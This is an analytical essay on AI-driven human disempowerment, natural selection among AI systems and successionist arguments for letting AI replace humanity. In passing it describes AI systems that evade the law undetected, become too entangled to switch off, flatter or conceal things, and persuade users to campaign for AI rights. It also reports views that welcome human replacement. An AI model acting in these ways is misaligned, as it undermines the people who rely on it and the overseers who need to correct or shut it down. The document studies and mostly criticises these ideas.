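Owning shares in AI companies may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that limits AI may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most restrictions to delay the process at best, unless countries agree on them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible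 plan for stopping it.

### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the AI systems that spread most widely will probably be bad for people, even if many developers build good ones. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies use different systems for different jobs, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers drop products that perform badly.

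Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second system has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is so involved in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be a disaster. The second is more likely to still be running in ten years. Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish" because they help a system spread at others' expense, even if the system doesn't intend anything.

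Competition also leads people to supervise less. If an AI has written good advertisements for a year, the company using it may stop checking them, and later give it a budget and the power to hire staff. Hendrycks thinks commanders facing certain defeat might reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons.

One objection is that people do the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and customers might make AI tamer in the same way. Hendrycks answers that customers select for what *seems* useful, which rewards flattery and concealment as well as real service. People will also do less of the selecting if AI systems eventually design their own successors.

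Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them needn't be alarming. Hendrycks points out that web browsers evolve too, and that Chrome replaced Internet Explorer without endangering anyone. His conclusion depends on fierce competition and on people losing control over which systems survive. He accepts that the strength of the pressure is an open question and that governments could reduce it by cooperating.

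### How ordinary harms could add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. She calls this kind of risk "accumulative" and contrasts it with "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster.

Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of this threatens the species. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and attempts to restore order fail because the public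 no longer trusts official information. Governments busy with crises at home cannot work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh thus connects the fear of ordinary harms with the fear for humanity's future. Losing a job or being deceived by a fake video is an ordinary harm, but if hundreds of millions of people suffer such harms, their society may be too poor, divided or distrustful to recover from a blackout that an earlier one would have survived. On this account, protecting people from fraud and unemployment also helps protect civilisation.

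This route need not involve replacement. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nobody takes humanity's place, and the blackouts would stop many of the machines too. She fears that the world will stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will work very well without people.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but trade and daily life largely recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. She would still need to explain why survivors could not rebuild, and the 2040 scenario ends before that question arises.

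### When would it be too late?

Kulveit and colleagues name no date or threshold, and they list the search for tipping points among the open questions for researchers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps explain why a tipping point would be hard to see. Humanity has no central authority that could lose control on a particular day. Humanity's control is its collective ability to set and change the goals that determine its future, and people may give up that ability through many small decisions that each make sense.

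Kulveit and colleagues think that extinction could plausibly follow, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of the world's resources. This is the weakest step in their argument. In a rich enough machine economy, feeding everyone might cost a tiny fraction of output, and a government or an AI system with even a little concern for people could pay for it. The danger is greatest if competition is so intense that any government or system that pays falls behind.

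Andrew Critch, who also described farmland disappearing under solar panels, is much more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI. He thought the loss of control would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Hendrycks argues that the process becomes very hard to reverse once AI systems control essential services and shape the next generation of AI, because people then have little influence over which systems survive. He warns that humans would become "a displaced, second-class species". Humans could be replaced in this sense for a long time without going extinct, although he also thinks AI systems might outcompete them altogether.

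*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a more practical obstacle, which it calls "irreversible entanglement". People may come to depend on AI as they now depend on power grids, so that switching it off would cause enormous disruption. They may also forget how to do the work themselves. But people who cannot switch a system off may still be able to redirect it, in which case they would not be permanently disempowered by Sienicki and Sienicki's test.

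Kasirzadeh places the point of no return later, at the shock that makes society collapse. Society may partially recover before then, although each recovery is harder than the last. She counts a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe whether or not everyone dies.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička doubts that humanity could be displaced without being attacked. He complains that feedback only makes matters worse in the accounts given by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, and he thinks writers on AI risk overlook resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand protection from AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines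 a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and social security than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of power is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

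Part of this criticism is unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains riots and wars, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to make it much harder. The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, because they lost. British workers later won better conditions through unions and the vote, when factory owners could not run their mills without them. AI might remove that bargaining power.

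The timing supports Jedlička's argument, because people who lose their bargaining power slowly still have most of it when they begin to object. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that resistance would fail depends on people noticing the danger too late or being unable to agree on a response. They give reasons for expecting both. Wages may rise for years first, and each country has an incentive to leave it to others to hold back.

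Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that the mere expectation of superintelligence might cause. The "technological singularity" is the point at which AI begins to advance beyond human understanding or control. Expectations can make themselves true, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing ruin it by withdrawing their money. A prediction of superintelligence might instead prevent itself from coming true, if it led people to ban AI research.

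Such an upheaval could do great harm, and Jedlička does not assume it would save anyone. A failed revolt might strengthen the people in power for decades. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could play out for a long time before unrest broke out. His argument gives good reason to expect a more turbulent future than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it does not establish that people would end up in control.

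*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, is sceptical for other reasons. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by a few people gaining extreme power. It suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appeared, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be wise, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that an AI can do exactly what its owner asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. An honest AI adviser might warn a company director that replacing all her staff will weaken democracy, but she would still have to compete with companies that had replaced theirs.

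### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Most of the evidence so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. The study looked for signs that an assistant might distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and some users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower someone became more common over time, but the researchers could not say why.

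Someone who sends her partner a message that an AI wrote has let the AI make a private decision. That is a reason for concern about the people involved, but it is much weaker evidence that humanity is losing control over its future, because she can still vote and earn a living. The evidence would be stronger if millions of people took political advice from AI in the same way.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

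Disempowerment = V(alone) − E[V(with advice)]

The first term is how well the person could have done without the AI, judged by the goals she started with. The second is how well she can now expect to do by those same goals, given how the advice has affected her behaviour and situation. If she could have reached outcomes worth 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. If the advice helps her, the index is negative. The model leaves out cases in which the AI changes what she wants, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about culture, because a person whose goals have changed may still feel free.

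*Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. This shift is consistent with both an early stage of gradual disempowerment and ordinary automation in which people stay in charge. The supervisors' power to overrule the AI, and how often they use it, would be better evidence than their job titles.

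Armed forces face a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders might cede their authority to AI before anyone notices, and argues that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture humans still create. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand their laws. Workers' share of national income is easier to track because statisticians already publish it. It is also a better warning sign than wages, since workers' pay can rise while their share of a fast-growing economy falls.

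## Would replacement be bad if the successors were better than us?

Kulveit and colleagues consider it a loss if people stop steering their own future. Some scientists, philosophers and investors would not mind, provided that whatever took over was better than people. Andrew Critch gave the name "successionism" to the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. Its supporters often compare AI to a child who grows up to surpass its parents.

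### The case for succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his book *Mind Children* (1988) on a comparison between intelligent machines and children. In a passage that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, he writes that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by creating the minds that will replace them. Moravec welcomed this. He argued that parents pass on languages, skills and sciences along with their genes, and that a machine can inherit all of these except the genes as well as a child can. He expected "the children of our minds" to flourish without biology.

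Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, makes the same comparison, asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics", which Landymore summarises in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton sees nothing sacred about human beings. He calls them "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but says they may not always be. If humanity were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, he thought "it would be OK" for people to give way.

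Google co-founder Larry Page's view is known only from other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page arguing with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. In Tegmark's account, Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, according to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

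He held another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, which the journalist Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

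Over drinks, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, although only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he would be content if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on. The same argument would apply to a library of human writing.

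The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's tendency to produce ever more intelligent systems. He thinks people should help by building advanced AI as fast as they can, and writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the universe does tend towards intelligence, nobody is obliged to help it along, just as nobody is obliged to help stars burn out. Vox lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among e/acc's powerful admirers, but an investor may like the movement because it favours fast technology and few rules, without considering whether AI should replace humans.

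The philosopher Derek Shiller offered a more careful argument in 2017. He supposes that people will one day be able to create artificial creatures with whatever minds they choose, and that these creatures could have better lives than humans. The planet's resources are finite, and those that sustain a human could sustain an artificial creature instead. In a passage that Torres quotes, Shiller concludes that "the beneficent thing to do" is to have artificial children instead of natural ones. Humanity would then end because people stopped having natural children, without anyone being killed.

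Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth can support either 10 billion people whose lives are each worth 50 units of wellbeing, or 20 billion artificial creatures whose lives are each worth 80. Total wellbeing is 500 billion units in the human world and 1,600 billion in the artificial one. The argument for replacement has some force even for readers who dislike adding up wellbeing across lives, because every creature in the second world is better off than anyone in the first, and people who are never born have no grounds for complaint.

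But the same calculation would apply to the successors. As soon as someone designed a creature whose life was worth 90, the 20 billion would have to stop reproducing too. And anyone who doubts, as Narveson and Frick do, that creating happy people makes the world better would see no more reason to create happy machines than happy people.

### Inevitable, permissible or desirable?

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo recounts that an employee of a large AI company told her he could see no alternative to a benevolent AI ruling people permanently once superintelligence exists. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying. He thinks replacement is inevitable but does not want it. Others combine the claims that replacement will happen, that it would be acceptable and that it would be good, but an argument for one of these claims may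 not support the others.

Sutton has said both that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people "should not resist" it, although it may "displace us from existence". If nothing could stop it, resistance would be futile, but that would not make resistance wrong. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still treat their patients. Sutton might reply that a fight would only make the transition worse. That is a sensible worry, but if people's choices can affect how the transition goes, they may also affect whether it happens.

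A better outcome doesn't automatically give anyone the right to bring it about. A surgeon who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five would leave more people alive, but hardly anyone thinks surgeons may do this. Someone could likewise believe that a planet of blissful machines would be better than the present one and still think nobody may impose it. Conversely, if every couple on Earth freely decided against having children, on many views they would have wronged nobody, but the result might still be very sad.

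Sutton's "it would be OK" is a conditional claim that replacement is permissible. Page reportedly made the stronger claim that the next step is desirable. He also called it natural, which adds little, because harmful things such as malaria are natural too. Faggella's definition includes his condition, that people would gladly prefer the successor to themselves, so such a successor is bound to be acceptable to those people. His definition doesn't show that one can exist or specify whose preference would count.

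### Artificial heirs as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want humanity to survive and propose artificial successors only as a fallback, in case a slow disaster such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses makes extinction unavoidable. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if life exists nowhere else, everything of value in the universe may be on Earth. Successors that preserved some of what is good about people would then save some of that value.

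Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother asks a robot, Klara, to study her sick daughter Josie closely enough to take her place. They imagine robots that learn a person's voice, tastes, purposes and affections, take in a large store of recorded memories, and carry on when the person dies. In the novel, the mother never needs the copy because Josie recovers, and Klara comes to doubt that it would have worked. She decides that what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her.

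It would be impossible to build billions of these robots, so someone would have to choose which people to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to leave out criminals, whether to favour old people because they have experienced more, and whether a society of gentle robots like Klara would manage without a few tougher characters. They doubt that the world's cultures could agree, and would entrust the choice to a machine-learning system, perhaps after a democratic vote to rely on it. But the system could select people's "better angels" only if its makers had given it some idea of what counts as better, and the same cultures would have to agree on that.

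The robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much, but not all, of what matters would then be lost. The robots could add to knowledge and treat one another well. They might even restart life from chemical ingredients and guide evolution back towards beings like humans.

The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* objects that this plan accepts extinction too readily, and that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing the disaster, including any that AI might cause. A rogue superintelligence could also interfere with the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors, if it were ready in time, might stop the rogue system. The commentator answers that a network strong enough to protect the successors should also be able to protect the humans.

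The commentator then defends them on one point, arguing that nobody can be certain of preventing every disaster, so it would be irresponsible to refuse to think about what to do if prevention fails. A homeowner can similarly buy fire insurance and still rely on smoke alarms. But the comparison holds only if the premium is small, and an industry that could build a population of humanlike robots would be very expensive.

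The more serious objection is that the successors might not be conscious. The commentator imagines being offered many extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking. A person might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish a novel in that time, but neither they nor any reader would be aware of it. Few people would want those years. A planet of unconscious robots would be much the same, because no one would be aware of the discoveries they made. The commentator concludes that the proposal makes far more sense as an argument for creating conscious AI.

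The sleepwalker example doesn't affect the hope that the robots might bring conscious life back. If a virus had killed everyone and then died out for lack of hosts, machines that restored humanity would be extremely valuable whether or not they felt anything, though they would be caretakers and not really successors.

### The people who are already here

Nobody would be killed in Shiller's gentle version, but the living would still lose something. The last generation would grow old without children around them, and people who plant oaks or work on cures that take a long time to develop would need other reasons to do so. Almost everyone would also have to agree to stop having children, because a few thousand people in one valley could keep the species going. Any realistic plan to end humanity would therefore have to override some people's wishes.

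Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, similarly objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. He also denies that people alive today have any right to decide this for everyone who might come after them. A successionist could answer that no parent asks a child's permission to be born, and that refusing to build successors is also a decision about the future. But people who refuse now can change their minds later, which may be impossible once they have handed over control of the world.

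Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped found modern AI, said in an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future", and that this "should be criminalized". He explained that he would outlaw attempts to build AI systems that could overpower people and were designed to be self-interested, which would still leave Sutton free to argue for succession.

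### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

During the argument at the party, Page accused Musk of "speciesism". Philosophers who write about animals use this word for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and they compare it to racism. If a machine could suffer as much as a person, it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain just because it is made of chips rather than cells.

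That is a good objection to tormenting a conscious machine, but it has much less force against someone who simply doesn't want humanity to end. Until the successors exist, she is not neglecting anyone's interests, just as a couple who decide against a fourth child have not mistreated that child. Once conscious machines exist, they may well deserve protection, energy and perhaps a vote, but that would not entitle them to the whole planet. Danes matter as much as Norwegians do, and nobody infers that Norwegians should be replaced if Danes turn out to be happier.

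People can also defend their attachment to humanity directly. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Finneron-Burns appeals to a similar feeling of kinship. A father who saves his own daughter from a fire before going back for a stranger's child does not believe the stranger's child matters less.

Racists also appeal to kinship, so whether loyalty to one's own kind is an excuse depends on what people use it to justify. Wanting one's own kind to continue need not take anything from anyone, unlike driving other people off their land. The question would be harder if conscious machines already existed and there was not enough for everyone. Loyalty might then entitle humans to keep their share, but probably not to take more.

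It is also somewhat unclear what counts as one's own kind. Samuel agrees with the successionists that humans will not look the same in a million years, and she criticises humanists who see value only in people exactly as they are. Someone who would happily be succeeded by much-altered great-grandchildren has to explain why a machine trained on human books is so different. One answer is that the great-grandchildren would come from a long series of parents, each of whom had some say in what the next generation was like.

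### Nobody knows what the successors would be like

Shiller stipulates that his artificial creatures have good lives, but real developers cannot yet choose an AI system's goals with any confidence, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test that the philosopher Susan Schneider and a colleague devised, which includes asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self. Lavazza and Vilaça think current language models could easily pass because they learned from people who often write about such things.

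A test of moral worth would face a similar problem, because a system seeking power would have good reason to seem worthy while people were still deciding. Kulveit points out that chatbots have already charmed some users into emotional dependence and into campaigning for AI rights. He says this shows progress in persuasion, which people could mistake for progress in ethics. He also complains that successionists defend the mild claim that some form of succession might be good one day, then write as though they had defended the forms likely to happen if nobody intervenes.

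This uncertainty is a strong argument for waiting. If humanity's successors might last ten million years, a century spent making sure that they were conscious, decent and welcome would take up about 0.001% of that time. The main reply is that humanity might destroy itself first and leave no successors. If the risk of that were 0.1% a year, the risk over a century would be nearly 10%, a far greater expected loss than the delay itself. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it improved the odds of a good outcome by more than that. Someone who thinks near-future AI systems are as likely as not to be misaligned would expect it to.

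### Why the belief spreads

In October 2025 Kulveit tried to explain why successionism appeals to people, leaving aside whether it is true. He thinks that ideas often spread because they relieve tension in the people who adopt them, and that people who build AI feel a lot of it. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic but are making it more powerful anyway, and like everyone else they want to be the heroes of their own lives. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad in itself. They want to be on the winning side, and they have grown up believing that technology makes life better.

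Successionism removes all of this. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the person building it is doing something noble, obsolescence is a kind of parenthood, and progress is still good. Kulveit thinks the doctrine could have arisen without anyone designing it. People combine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the widening of moral concern to include animals, and grand theories about where history is going, and they repeat the most comforting combinations. AI systems may now be repeating them too, as some chatbots talk to users about partnership between humans and AI, or about cosmic evolution.

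The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. It also doesn't show that successionism is false, because people can believe true things for comforting reasons. A man may believe that his wife loves him because he couldn't bear to think otherwise, and still be right. If such explanations did refute beliefs, they would also refute the fear that AI will kill everyone, since people who hold it may enjoy knowing a momentous secret.

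Kulveit's explanation affects how much weight to give other people's opinions, but not whether the arguments for succession are sound. If many AI researchers favour succession, and would probably favour it whether or not the arguments were any good, their agreement is poor evidence for it. Kulveit doubts that the arguments are the main reason people favour succession, because questions about what is ultimately valuable are so hard that a clever person can find a profound-sounding reason for almost any answer. That may be true of someone with a career to justify, but it explains less about why a philosopher who doesn't build AI would publish such an argument.

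### Who actually wants humanity to end?

Torres calls these views "pro-extinctionism" and says they are close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Torres bases this charge partly on the view that many technologists object only to final extinction, in which humanity leaves no successors.

The description fits Shiller, who explicitly proposes that people "engineer our extinction". It fits Faggella fairly well, since he wants a successor to take over and thinks it silly to preserve the species as it is. Sutton would accept humanity's disappearance under a certain condition, but he doesn't say that it has been met. The remarks Tegmark attributes to Page are about freedom for digital minds and don't mention anyone dying.

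Torres's other examples are weaker. When a *New York Times* interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time and then said yes. He wants people to become immortal and radically different, but he would like to keep his own body. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that someone can copy it into a computer. Wanting this for himself does not imply that he thinks everyone else should vanish.

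Eliezer Yudkowsky is the most surprising name on the list, because he campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, also by Torres, quotes him at greater length. In an exchange with Faggella, Yudkowsky considered a case where sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off," but insisted that people do not face that trade-off. Faggella's podcast interview with him, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, discusses AI governance and improving human minds as a less dangerous route to greater intelligence.

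Saying what one would do in an imaginary case is not recommending that anyone bring it about. Many people say they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, without wanting anyone to create that situation. Another quotation sounds like a threat when taken out of context. Yudkowsky mused that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. He had just described a future in which people have become "beings of light" and might take the sun apart for its energy, and he suggested that they might spare the Earth for sentimental reasons. In the same conversation he saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth with no changes to their minds.

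But Torres has a point, because Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism did not worry him. He feared that the organism would not be better. He also wonders whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once parents could have enhanced ones. If everyone came to agree that it was not, *Homo sapiens* would die out peacefully. His institute wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". He does not want the species to stay as it is for ever, though a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might well assume that he does. But his present campaign would keep the species alive, which matters a good deal when the alternative he fears is everyone's death.

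Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace humans from people who say the two could coexist. Torres calls the second group non-successionist pro-extinctionists and includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, while conceding that he would probably never say in public that humanity should die out. Torres argues that this group counts as pro-extinctionist because coexistence is implausible, since posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and would want the land and energy that humans use.

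That may be a sound prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about something very similar. But it concerns what posthumans would do, while the charge is about what Amodei and others want. Someone who supports a reckless plan because he expects it to turn out well is mistaken, perhaps disastrously, but he does not favour the disaster. The term "pro-extinctionism" hides this difference. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* raises a related doubt about whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined that acronym for a loosely connected group of futurist beliefs.

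Estimates of how many people in the industry welcome replacement vary widely, partly because they measure different views. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, a critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports "handover", in which a benevolent AI takes permanent control and people live on under its care. This would be replacement without extinction. The figure is one writer's impression, not a survey result. Amodei rejected handover in late November 2026. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for it, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

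Page once accused Musk of favouring his own species, but Musk now faces the opposite complaint. In 2014 he said he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took him to mean that machines should replace people. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. It normally stays on the disk afterwards, so the metaphor leaves open whether Musk expects any people to remain.

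## How is the fear framed in public debate, and does it crowd out present harms?

A few months after Elon Musk wondered whether humans were a "boot loader" for superintelligence, he told an MIT audience that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He compared building it to "summoning the demon" and suggested national or international regulation. In this comparison, the danger comes partly from the demon and partly from the person who summons it, confident that he can control it.

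In December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said a machine could redesign itself faster and faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "would be superseded". Hawking did not distinguish extinction from replacement. He blamed no company or country, since he saw the machine itself as the danger. In a newspaper article that May, he had supported more research as the remedy.

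The nonprofit Future of Life Institute warned of human replacement alongside more ordinary harms in its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, to automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of civilisation. It criticised AI laboratories for what it called an out-of-control race, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

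It called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Six months would have done little to protect jobs, but the Institute wanted the time used to write shared safety rules. It also asked for new regulators, labels on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

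Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement leaves out the earlier warnings about jobs and replacement. Its wording covers both a machine takeover and a pathogen that somebody designed with AI. It accuses nobody, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign, and it proposes no remedy beyond making the risk a priority. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the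 most severe risks and that the organisers wanted to open up discussion.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went well beyond asking for a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that early signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The preamble presents the companies that openly aim to build superintelligence as the source of danger. It lists fears in roughly ascending order, from economic obsolescence and disempowerment through lost freedom and dignity to "even potential human extinction". The fear of replacement came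 up again in signatories' comments. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", in a collection published as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive. He argued that a worldwide ban would need a worldwide enforcer with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the risk. He also could not see how existing research would continue if nobody could build a system until it was proven safe. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. The blogger thezvi, who recounts the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed to show people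 who oppose a rush to superintelligence how many others agree with them. Ball's objection is a good one if the statement is treated as a draft law, but it has less force if the statement is a protest.

### The warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

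Two colleagues who had not resigned supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen quote all three in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

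This is the fear of extinction stated plainly, by people who work for the companies they describe as dangerous. Coxon blamed the two companies for different things. He wrote that staff at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic have, but race to get there first because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Marks also blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. A Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a doom loop.

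Two months later a similar warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) starts with harms that have already occurred. Criminals have faked recordings of politicians and used AI to attack cities' water and power systems, and armies are deploying weapons that leave commanders less time to think. Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming still" that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival.

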